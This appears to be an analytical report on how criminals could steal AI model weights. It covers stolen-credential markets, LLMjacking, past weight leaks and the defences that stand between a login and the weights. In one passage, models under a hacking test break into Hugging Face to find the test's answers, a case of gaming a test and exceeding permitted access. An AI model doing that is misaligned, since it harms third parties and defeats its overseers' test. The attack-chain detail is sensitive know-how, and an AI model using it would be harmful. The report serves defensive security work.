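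Regions differ in more than who attacks them, and Asia and the Pacific had both a high rate of espionage and the highest share of credential abuse, at 25%. But the Northern American cases come closest in the report to a sample of attacks by ordinary criminals, and many leading AI developers are based there. Based on those cases, the overall figure of 13% probably understates how often criminals start with a stolen login.

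### A share of breaches is not a probability

These percentages describe only organisations that have had a breach that somebody noticed and reported. Reading them as the chance that a company will suffer a breach is a common mistake, according to Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report.

Suppose that 5% of companies of a certain type have a breach in a given year. Out of 1,000 such companies, 50 would have a breach, and if 13% of breaches begin with credential abuse, six or seven would have one that began that way. Each company's chance of such a breach is then 5% × 13%, or 0.65%, a twentieth of the headline figure of 13%. If the yearly rate of breaches were 20%, the chance would be 2.6%. The 5% and 20% are only illustrations. Verizon can't supply the real rate, because it collects cases from victims and has no matching count of companies that had no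 breach.

Readers can also mistake a falling share for a falling number of breaches. Credential abuse fell from 22% of breaches to 13%, but the number that began with it would still have risen if total breaches had grown by more than about 70%. Verizon's total did grow considerably, though it is impossible to say how much of the growth came from more crime and how much from better data collection.

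Even the correct probability would cover the theft of any kind of data. The most common kind in Verizon's cases was internal material such as emails, plans and reports, which attackers took in 67% of breaches. The vector figures measure only how attackers get into a company, not whether they reach its best-protected files.

### Where AI developers fit in

There are too few AI developers to affect any of these results. If all twelve companies on METR's list of published safety policies had suffered a breach in the same year, those breaches would have made up about 0.05% of Verizon's cases.

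Readers also cannot identify the AI developers in this data. Verizon removes victims' names and groups the victims into broad industries. An AI developer might appear under "Information", which had 1,099 breaches and also includes publishers and telephone companies, or under "Professional", which had 2,558 and includes law firms. Company size does not help, because Verizon did not know it for two-thirds of the victims. Of the rest, 94% had 1,000 employees or fewer. Mandiant's high-tech category is just as broad, and it may top the list partly because of which companies hire Mandiant.

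The leading developers also have far more money for security than the typical victim, which could change how criminals get in as well as how often. Many attacks use old flaws that a well-run company would have fixed. Verizon found that 80% of the catalogued flaws that attackers were exploiting almost every day dated from before 2024. A developer that patches promptly would avoid most of those, so stolen logins and deception would make up a larger share of successful attacks.

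Prompt patching is less useful against zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Ordinary criminals rarely find such flaws themselves, but they can use them once others have found them. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP released a fix in April 2025, and Google's analysts tracked six more using it afterwards. A well-funded developer has to patch a flaw like that within days, and its other defences have to stop attackers until then.

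The data are also likely to miss quiet thefts of model weights. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and its victims usually find out quickly because their systems stop working or a ransom note arrives. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many cases are available. A thief who copied a checkpoint and left everything running would give the company no such warning. Victims often don't notice intrusions themselves. According to Kutscher, the first evidence came from inside the organisation in only 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. A theft that the company missed and no outsider had reason to report would never enter the statistics.

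## How does the trade in stolen access work?

A criminal who wants to get into a company's systems can buy a working login instead of stealing one, often for less than $1,000. Usually one criminal steals the password, another checks that it works and a third uses it for theft or extortion, so nobody needs the skills for the whole attack. AI companies leak keys and passwords much as other companies do. But a purchased login normally opens only one account or machine, and the buyer may have to break into other systems to reach any model weights.

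### From infected computer to ransom

The trade often starts with an infostealer, a malicious program that copies the passwords and session tokens saved on a computer. People typically install one by accident, along with a pirated program or a fake update. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* says the company recovered data from 13.2 million infections in 2025, with an average of 50 stolen credentials per infection. About 40% of the infected machines had antivirus or similar software. SpyCloud collects stolen data from criminal sources and sells warnings based on it, so it has a commercial reason to stress the scale of the problem.

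A session token can be more useful to a thief than a password. Websites give the browser a token after a login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Anyone who has the token can take over the session without the password or multifactor authentication. Tokens expire, but resetting the password does not necessarily cancel them.

Criminals call the data an infostealer takes from one computer a log. Logs commonly sell for only around $10 each because most contain little except personal accounts. Infostealer developers often rent the program to other criminals, who spread it and sell what it collects. Both groups make their money from volume and don't need to know where their victims work. An employee's work login can end up in a log because he once used it on the family computer.

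An initial access broker picks out the company logins and tests them. Brokers also break in through phishing, exposed remote-desktop services and vulnerable network equipment, according to the security company ZeroFox. In a listing, the broker may describe the victim's location, estimated revenue and security software, and how much the stolen account can do. The buyer pays to skip the work of breaking in, which ZeroFox says usually takes weeks.

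The final buyer is often a ransomware gang. In Verizon's data, the median ransom was $139,875, but 69% of victims paid nothing. The gang does the most work after the purchase, since it has to spread through the network, copy or lock the files, negotiate with the victim and launder the payment.

Ransomware groups take in far more money than the brokers who sell access. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) estimates from cryptocurrency records that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware groups received about $820 million, roughly 58 times as much. This ratio doesn't measure the return on buying access, because many gangs find their own way in, some buyers have no interest in ransomware, and brokers often buy from one another, so the same login can account for several payments. Chainalysis expects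 both totals to grow as it identifies more of the accounts involved.

Everyone in the chain risks arrest, but the trade has survived many police operations. American prosecutors have charged Kai West, alleging that he is IntelBroker, a prominent seller. In May 2025, police from several countries arrested leaders of malware groups and seized their servers, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Buyers can also lose their money if the victim changes the password before they use it.

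### Do leaked logins lead to attacks?

Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered an infostealer infection or another credential leak in the year before the attack. For half of those victims, the leak came within 95 days of the attack, which Help Net Security describes as evidence of a pipeline from infostealers to ransomware. Chainalysis found a similar sequence in its payment records, where surges in money going to brokers typically came about 30 days before rises in ransom payments and in the number of victims that gangs named publicly.

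The timing is consistent with gangs buying leaked logins and using them within weeks or months, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because leaks are so common. According to SpyCloud, small organisations in Verizon's data had a median of seven credential leaks a year, and larger ones had 20. If seven leaks occurred at random times in a year, an organisation would have about a seven in eight chance of at least one in any given 95-day period, whether or not a gang attacked it. SpyCloud's account does not compare the victims with similar organisations that escaped ransomware.

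A leaked login is a reason to reset passwords and cancel sessions quickly, but it does not mean an attack is likely. Most leaks evidently don't lead to an attack, since even the victims had several leaks for each attack they suffered.

### What access costs

Most price figures are asking prices that security companies collect from criminal forums. The researchers usually can't see whether a sale took place or how much the buyer paid, and they miss private deals. Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* found that most listings in 2024 had asking prices between $500 and $3,000, but it warns that the four forums it covered do not give a complete picture.

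Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) examined 530 sale threads on five forums in the second half of 2025 and calculated an average asking price of $113,275, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Rapid7 concluded that brokers had become greedier and were going after larger companies. Of the recent figures, the $113,275 average is the least reliable guide to a normal price.

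Much of the rise probably comes from a change in the sample. The earlier study covered three forums. For the new one, Rapid7 added DarkForums and RAMP, which together supplied 81% of the threads. DarkForums, which is relatively easy to join, had by far the highest prices. The average price on RAMP, which admits members by invitation, was just under $6,400. Among the original forums, prices rose to six times their earlier level on Exploit and fell by half on BreachForums.

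Brokers also appear to receive much less than these asking prices suggest. If all 530 threads had carried the average price, sellers would have been asking for about $60 million in six months, but Chainalysis traced only $14 million to brokers in all of 2025. Even allowing for payments it missed, many of the expensive listings probably sold for much less or did not sell at all.

Darkweb IQ, which monitors the criminal market, supplied Chainalysis with figures on access that brokers offer privately. Darkweb IQ's monthly counts for 2025 total 8,873 offers, ranging from 460 in November to 1,127 in June. In the second half of the year, it counted about eight private offers for every public thread that Rapid7 found. It reported that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an average of about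 $671 for 2025.

| Source | Access counted | Period | Asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberint | Listings on four forums | 2024 | Mostly $500 to $3,000, a few above $10,000 |
| Rapid7 | Listings on three forums | July to December 2024 | Average $2,726 |
| Rapid7 | Listings on five forums | July to December 2025 | Average $113,275; just under $6,400 on RAMP |
| SpyCloud | Ordinary and administrator accounts | Published 2026 | About $700 and $1,300 |
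| Darkweb IQ, in Chainalysis | Access to victims | Early 2026 | Average $439 |

Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in prices to automation, AI tools and the large supply of infostealer logs, which have put a lot of cheap access of limited use on the market. It says tested access that gives control over a large company's network still sells at a premium.

The amount of control a stolen account gives is one of the clearest influences on its price. In SpyCloud's figures, an administrator account costs nearly twice as much as an ordinary one, because the buyer does not have to find a way to gain more control. Among offers where Rapid7 recorded the account type, 43% were for an ordinary user's account on a company network and 32% were for an administrator account that controls the whole network.

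A victim's revenue is a less dependable guide to the price of access, although brokers cite it to justify what they charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. On Exploit, the average revenue that sellers claimed for their victims fell from about $314 million to $58 million in the same year that prices there rose sixfold. Brokers get these figures from their own online research, which may be wrong. A broker who sets prices by revenue would probably undercharge for access to an AI start-up that has few sales but owns a valuable model.

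Neither Rapid7 nor Chainalysis reports how long listings stay open. Access lasts until the victim changes the password, ends the session or repairs the flaw, so most sellers have a reason to hurry, although some on RAMP advertised long-lasting access. Two accounts posted almost 80% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed, so the figures could change considerably if one busy seller retired or was arrested.

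### LLMjacking and the resale of AI models

Some criminals use stolen access to run AI models at the victim's expense. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents that Mandiant handled this year. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges in some of these incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Companies call in Mandiant for serious incidents, so a typical case probably costs less.

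The charges grow quickly because a program can send requests much faster than a person. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that attackers in one case made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Companies that don't use AI can also be victims. In several incidents, attackers got into a company's cloud account and switched on model services that it had never activated.

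Groups in this trade have begun to specialize, as ransomware groups have. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google saw some groups concentrate on gaining access while others made money from it. The second kind of group runs what Google calls "LLM Mixers". These services pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests through them, so customers can use the models without handling a key.

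One service selling stolen access charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs. The service would have needed to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so the victim's bill is a poor measure of what the criminals earned. Even so, Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

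Some attackers search the internet for models that anyone can reach instead of using brokers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold the access. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems in December 2025 and January 2026. A decoy run by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026). Decoys measure attempts, many of them automated, and don't show how often criminals succeed against real companies.

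The victims in Google's cases were financial, retail, technology and transport companies, which suggests that most were customers of AI developers and did not hold the developers' weights. However, Muncaster notes that intruders also tried to gain more powerful access and looked for more cloud credentials. The same search inside an AI developer's own cloud account could bring them closer to the weights.

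### Are logins to AI companies for sale?

Criminals trade logins for AI products. SpyCloud found 6.2 million credentials and tokens for AI tools in criminal sources in 2025. The company does not say how many belonged to employees of AI developers, but the proportion must be tiny, because a leading developer has thousands of employees and its products have many millions of users. A stolen customer login may expose the customer's conversations or paid subscription, but it does not give access to the developer's internal systems.

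An employee's login is much more dangerous and harder to spot in the market. Brokers often describe a victim by country, industry and revenue without naming it, partly because security companies read the same forums. Information technology companies accounted for 10.8% of the offers in Rapid7's study, but that category covers far more than AI. A broker might sell access to an AI developer without outsiders recognising the victim, and might not know what is on the company's servers.

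There is better evidence on keys that AI companies have leaked in public. Programmers use keys to connect their software to other services, and sometimes leave them in code they post on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The cloud security company Wiz searched for such keys for its *Exposure Report*, which covered the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI businesses. Of those with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret, such as a key, that Wiz could verify.

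Wiz looked in places that ordinary scans often miss, including old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal pages. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public code and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public code repositories and no leaks that Wiz could find, so careful companies can avoid the problem. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the affected companies reached no one or got no reply.

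The 65% figure counts a company with one minor leak the same as a company that leaked a powerful key, so it does not measure how many of these companies had exposed their weights. Many of the keys were for outside services, such as the voice generator ElevenLabs or Weights & Biases, which developers use to track training. The list also leaves out public companies such as Google and Meta.

One of the leaks, which Wiz found in a deleted copy of some code, was a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stores the model files, so anyone with such access could normally download the weights. Wiz did not name the company or report that anyone had stolen the models, and a collection that large probably includes many experiments of little value. But anyone who knew where to look could have obtained the token without paying or going through a broker.

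### Why cheap access does not make weights cheap

The average login, at $439, would use less than 5% of the $10,000 that RAND allows for an operation by a lone professional. Even RAMP's average of almost $6,400 is within that budget. Most of the criminals considered here could therefore afford access to some company, but that is only the first step towards stealing a model's weights.

A stolen login gives the buyer the same access its owner had. An account from the sales department may open email and customer records but nothing related to model training. Even an administrator of the office network may have no authority over the separate cloud systems where an AI developer keeps its checkpoints. The buyer would have to find those systems, gain permission to read the files and copy them out before anyone noticed the intrusion.

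Ransomware gangs can make money from almost any company that needs its files, so they can choose from whatever access brokers are selling. A criminal who wants a leading model needs access to one of a few companies, and has to wait for a suitable login to appear or pay somebody to obtain it. The average price of access across all victims is therefore a poor estimate of what that would cost.

A broker who knew that a login gave direct access to valuable weights would have little reason to sell it for $439. Cheap access is more likely to be limited or untested, or to come from a seller who hasn't realised its value. In that last case, a buyer could get access to the weights by luck, especially at a smaller company where a single credential unlocks the model storage.

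## Have criminals already taken model weights?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reported no known, confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true of the most capable models, but an intruder took the weights of a commercial image generator in 2022. In October 2026, criminals broke into the inference provider Fireworks AI and seem to have reached some customers' unfinished models, although it is unclear whether they copied any.

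### The NovelAI leak

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, days after the company launched its image generator, somebody broke into its GitHub account and other code repositories. The stolen files, including the weights of the image models, soon spread through file-sharing networks. The models were only a few gigabytes each, so hobbyists could run them on gaming PCs, and some used them to build popular free models.

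This seems to contradict the experts' statement, but both can be true if "weight theft" means a break-in that takes the finished weights of a frontier model. NovelAI made its image models by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, on more pictures. They were worth paying for, but they were not among the most capable AI of their time. Thousands of people had the stolen models, so it seems too strict to say the theft was not "confirmed" because NovelAI's announcement of the breach mentioned leaked software and source code.

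The narrow definition makes sense for a report about severe risks to society, but it is less useful for judging what criminals can do, because thieves can use the same methods against small and large companies. Under the broader definition, weight theft has been on record since 2022.

It is less certain that the thief was an ordinary criminal. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, and giving the files away is an odd choice for someone who wants money. The NovelAI theft shows that an outsider could take weights from a company's code storage, but not that anyone has profited from it.

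### The break-ins at Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and helps them train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. METR's list of twelve developers with published safety policies does not include Fireworks.

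On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The security engineer David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had used these credentials to read the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test their models. Those settings included keys and tokens for other services. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or requests to models.

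A second break-in followed less than three weeks later. On 23 October, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines had a security incident. The next day, an intruder used that company's systems "to reach Fireworks development machines and then run an unauthorized workload", according to a bulletin quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A workload is a computing job, so this could mean anything from searching files to running a model at Fireworks's expense. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

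Fireworks published that second bulletin on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It said the breach had also affected customers' account details and billing records and, for a small number of customers, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal, which quotes the bulletin. Fireworks said it does not store payment card numbers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin, reports that the company had no evidence that the intruders had seen customers' prompts or the models' answers, which its main services do not keep by default.

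| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials and starts to contain it |
| 7 October | An attacker uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and alerts Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23 October | The cloud company hosting Fireworks's research machines has a security incident |
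| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks's development machines through that company |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace distributes a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
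| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its second bulletin, which mentions incomplete models |
| 10 November | Uber files breach notices with American states |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes the results of its investigation |

### Did the intruders copy any models?

The bulletin of 9 November describes the closest thing on record to ordinary criminals stealing weights, but it doesn't establish that they did. Fireworks reported an "impact" on incomplete models, which could mean that the intruder copied the files or only had the access needed to do so.

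News reports described the same bulletin in different ways. Greig first wrote that cybercriminals stole billing information and "AI-specific data", but later that they "gained access" to billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. 杨 listed unfinished weights among the data the intruders accessed, under a heading that said the weights had leaked. These differences probably reflect the writers' choice of words more than extra knowledge.

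The evidence that the intruders took keys is much stronger, because somebody later used one to copy data belonging to Cursor, a customer. No comparable evidence has emerged for the weights. Under Verizon's rule, the exposure of the models would so far count as an incident, not a breach.

"Incomplete" could also mean either that the models were checkpoints from unfinished training, which a thief could run, or that the intruders reached only some of each model's files, which could be useless without the rest. 杨 took it to mean unfinished training. David's phrase, "incomplete model weights", fits either meaning.

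The models belonged to a small number of customers, whom Fireworks has not named. Cursor used Fireworks to train models as well as run them, so it could have had unfinished models there, but its account of the incident does not list any among its losses. Notion and Uber have not reported losing models either.

Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so the incomplete models were probably versions that customers were adapting with their own data. A thief could download the original for free, so only the adaptation would be worth stealing. Customers often adapt a model by training a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original weights. A file of these numbers can be thousands of times smaller than the full model, so it would be quick to copy and its theft would be hard to notice. It might be valuable to the customer's competitors, but it would not give criminals a capability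 that the public lacked.

Fireworks has not said how its internal credentials first got out. An infostealer, a phishing message, a key left in public code or a dishonest employee would each fit the published facts. The cause affects what lessons others can draw from the case, because a stronger login system would stop some of these but do little about others.

Accounts also differ on who was responsible. Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks made this link for the early October incident and gave no information about who was behind the later one. Greig blames cybercriminals for both, and 杨 treats the two as stages of a single attack by the same group. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check Fireworks's attribution.

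The Bloomberg article, the most careful of these accounts on this point, connects the incomplete models to the early October incident. The order of David's summary of the bulletin suggests the same connection. If that is right, the group that Fireworks identified as criminal reached the weights. If the models were exposed on 24 October instead, the culprit is unknown.

The most likely explanation is that a profit-seeking group reached some half-trained models while looking for something else. Sellers of stolen AI access want keys, which they can use or sell immediately. They would have little use for a company's unfinished model. But an intruder who can read a customer's storage may copy everything and sort through it later.

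### What happened to Uber, Cursor and Notion

The consequences for three customers are much better documented than what happened to the models. They show that criminals can reach several companies through one supplier. Each company traces its incident to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

An attacker used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks, an Uber supplier, to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for it, without setting off Uber's alerts. According to Bot Mutiny, breach notices list 3,430 people in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island, for a total of 7,870. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) rounds this to nearly 7,900. The real number is higher, because Uber also notified drivers in California without saying how many, and Illinois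 was still waiting for a figure.

Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, but Uber did not hear about it until 9 October. The attacker read Uber's data in between, on 7 October. A developer that lets an outside host store its weights faces the same delay, because it depends on the host to notice a theft and report it.

Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two used to share data for training models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy records of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The key could only read files, which prevents tampering but would not protect weights, since a thief only needs to read them.

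A few of the coding records contained other credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used, and found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials. One of the new credentials gave access to the system that distributes extensions (add-ons) for Cursor's program. On 29 October, the attacker used that access to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious version.

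The tampered extension was designed to give the attacker lasting remote access to Windows and Mac computers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). At most 5,000 users downloaded it, and not all of them were necessarily infected. Software developers are useful victims because their computers often hold keys to their employers' systems. Some of the affected users may work for AI companies, but nobody has reported that the attacker got into one this way.

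The attacker went from a read-only key at a supplier to the computers of Cursor's users in a few steps, most of which used a credential found in the previous step. Cursor says the attacker never reached its production systems or the separate system from which it ships its own program. Fewer than 0.05% of users had coding records exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had keys exposed. Separating its systems appears to have limited the damage, and a developer could protect its weights in a similar way.

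Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant stolen. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. For the vast majority of those, the data did not identify the author or the workspace unless people had typed identifying details. Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify the conversations, which helped customers understand their own use of AI.

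When a company says soon after a break-in that it has found no evidence of weight theft, its investigation may be incomplete. According to Notion's timeline, Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain only artificial test material. Four days later Fireworks said that real customer data might be involved, and it confirmed the final set on 8 November. Its public bulletins also changed. In early October Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, and a month later it reported that some had been affected.

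### Nvidia and OpenAI

Two earlier break-ins at leading technology companies show what intruders took when they might have looked for weights. In February 2022, the group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. The group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It published employees' login details and source code, including code for software that uses AI to sharpen video game images. It also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards.

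Lapsus$ is a good example of what a group can do with modest resources. Some of its members were teenagers. A US government review board found that the group mainly used simple methods, such as buying stolen logins, taking over phone numbers and paying employees for access. It wanted fame as well as money, so it does not quite fit the commodity criminal category, but ordinary criminals can buy or copy all of its methods.

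A few months before Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced a language model with 530 billion parameters, one of the largest in the world at the time. Lapsus$ also broke into Microsoft, in March 2022, and published some of its source code. There is no public sign that the group took the language model from either company or looked for it. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and few people outside the field would have known what the weights were worth. A similar group today would be more likely to know.

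The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had broken into an internal messaging system at OpenAI in early 2023 and taken details of how the company's technology worked from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In April 2023 they told staff and the board about the break-in, but not the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The incident stayed secret for more than a year. Although the intruder did not steal weights, the incident shows that the public record of break-ins at AI companies can have large gaps. Today's reporting laws might not make such an incident public either.

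### Leaks by people who had permission

People with authorized access have leaked more capable models than any known intruder has stolen. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the full set. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

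In Meta's tests, the largest LLaMA model performed close to the best language models that other laboratories had described in published research, so its leak is the nearest known case to a frontier model escaping its developer's control. But Meta had already sent the files to many people outside the company, so the person who leaked them did not have to defeat its security. The leak mainly shows the risk that one recipient will pass weights on when a company shares them widely.

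The French company Mistral also had a model leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy. A watermark can deter a customer who fears being caught, but it does not stop a leaked copy from spreading.

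Neither case involved a break-in or an attempt to make money, so neither is direct evidence about criminals. They do show that weights can be easier to get from people the developer has shared them with than from the developer. A criminal who stole the login of a LLaMA researcher or a Mistral customer could have taken the same files even if Meta and Mistral had made no security mistakes.

### The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

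In July 2026, an intruder got into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's models, which were being tested for hacking ability on ExploitGym and had gained internet access.

OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host material for the test, including its solutions. The models combined stolen credentials with zero-days to find a way to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, which anyone can download.

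No criminal took part and nobody stood to make money, so the incident does not count as an attack by commodity criminals. It is still relevant because Hugging Face also stores private models, and a thief with the same access could have looked for them. Criminals who could direct models this capable might no longer need to wait for someone else to find a zero-day.

In November 2026, a different model replaced one hosted by Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains open models and rents out computing power, for 53 hours. Replacing a model requires the ability to change files or settings on the system that runs it, whereas theft requires the ability to read the weights and send them elsewhere. One account may be able to do both, but the replacement alone is not evidence that any weights were stolen.

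### What the cases have in common

Few of these cases required an attack on a developer's best-protected systems. NovelAI's weights were in or near its code storage, outsiders had copies of the LLaMA and Mistral models, and the Fireworks customers had put their models on another company's computers. Most of the cases where the method is known involved valid credentials or legitimate permission, which fits the wider evidence on how criminals break into companies.

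The intruders mostly took things other than weights. Lapsus$ published source code, the intruder at OpenAI took messages, and the attackers in the Fireworks case used the keys they found to reach more data. They may have wanted these things more than weights, or code and keys may have been easier to reach. It is rarely possible to tell which from the public accounts.

In all three cases where weights definitely got out, somebody gave them away for free. These cases are on record partly because a developer cannot easily deny a leak when thousands of people have the files. A criminal who sold a model privately would want to keep the sale secret, and the buyer and the victim might too. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often thieves sell weights. No sale is on record, but that is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for a crime that victims always notice.

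Even so, there is no public record of a criminal taking a finished frontier model. LLaMA was the closest to one in quality, but someone with access to the files leaked it. The Fireworks intruders were the closest to ordinary criminals, but the models involved were incomplete and probably far less valuable, and the intruders may not have copied them.

| Case | How they got in | Who | What they reached | Did weights leave? |
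|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Break-in to GitHub and other code stores | Unknown | Source code and image models | Yes |
| Nvidia, February 2022 | Not fully public; the group often used bought logins and deception | Lapsus$ | Source code and employee logins | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Break-in to an internal messaging system | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Employees' technical discussions | No |
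| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved access | Unknown person with access to the files | The full set of models | Yes |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Early access for a customer | Customer's employee | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen credentials and zero-days | OpenAI's models during a test | Internal datasets and credentials | None reported |
| Fireworks, early October 2026 | Misused internal credentials; original loss unexplained | A profit-seeking group, according to Fireworks | Secrets, billing data, datasets and, on the likeliest reading, incomplete models | Unknown |
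| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Through an outside cloud host | Disputed | Development machines and more customer data | Unknown |

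## What stands between a stolen login and the weights?

A criminal who buys an employee's login to a leading AI developer probably couldn't read the weights, because few accounts have permission to open them. At a small company that keeps its models in ordinary cloud storage, one key might be enough to copy everything. The size of a frontier model offers limited protection, since a fast office connection can transfer a trillion parameters in a couple of hours.

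After the first entry, the thief still has to get through five stages.

| Stage | What the thief needs | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining wider permissions | An account with more authority than the stolen one | Separate networks, short-lived credentials, narrow permissions |
| Finding the weights | Knowledge of which systems hold them | Few copies in few places, decoys |
| Reading them | Permission to open the complete files | Approval by a second person, approved devices, tools that use the weights without handing them over |
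| Moving them out | Time and bandwidth before anyone reacts | Limits on outgoing traffic, alarms |
| Running them | Chips with enough memory, and suitable software | Cost and skill, or encryption if the thief has no key |

The company can stop a thief at any of these points, but one credential with broad access may get him past several at once. For example, an administrator of the storage system already has the necessary permissions, knows where the files are and may be able to read them.

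### Gaining permissions and finding the files

Criminals have plenty of practice at gaining wider permissions, because ransomware gangs need them to spread through a network. AI models carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but they used an ordinary weakness. According to *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the models took control of one machine and stole 136 credentials. One was a long-lived, reusable key to the company's private network, which they used to register 181 devices there over four days.

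Anthropic has published the most detail about how it tries to protect its weights from theft. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on weight security. Anthropic separates systems of different sensitivity, so that control of one does not give access to the next. It also requires users of privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour, so a stolen session for one of these accounts should be useful only briefly.

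Finding the weights probably takes more knowledge of AI companies than hacking skill. Internal documents, code and chat messages often mention where a team keeps its models, and a folder holding a terabyte of numbers is easy to recognise. But an intruder who searches widely may set off an alarm. Anthropic, for example, uses honeypots, decoy systems that no employee has a reason to touch.

### Where the copies are

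A popular model exists in many copies. The training cluster saves checkpoints, and researchers keep some of them in shared storage for experiments. Each group of machines that answers customers' requests has to load a full copy of the weights, and a large service runs many such groups in several data centres.

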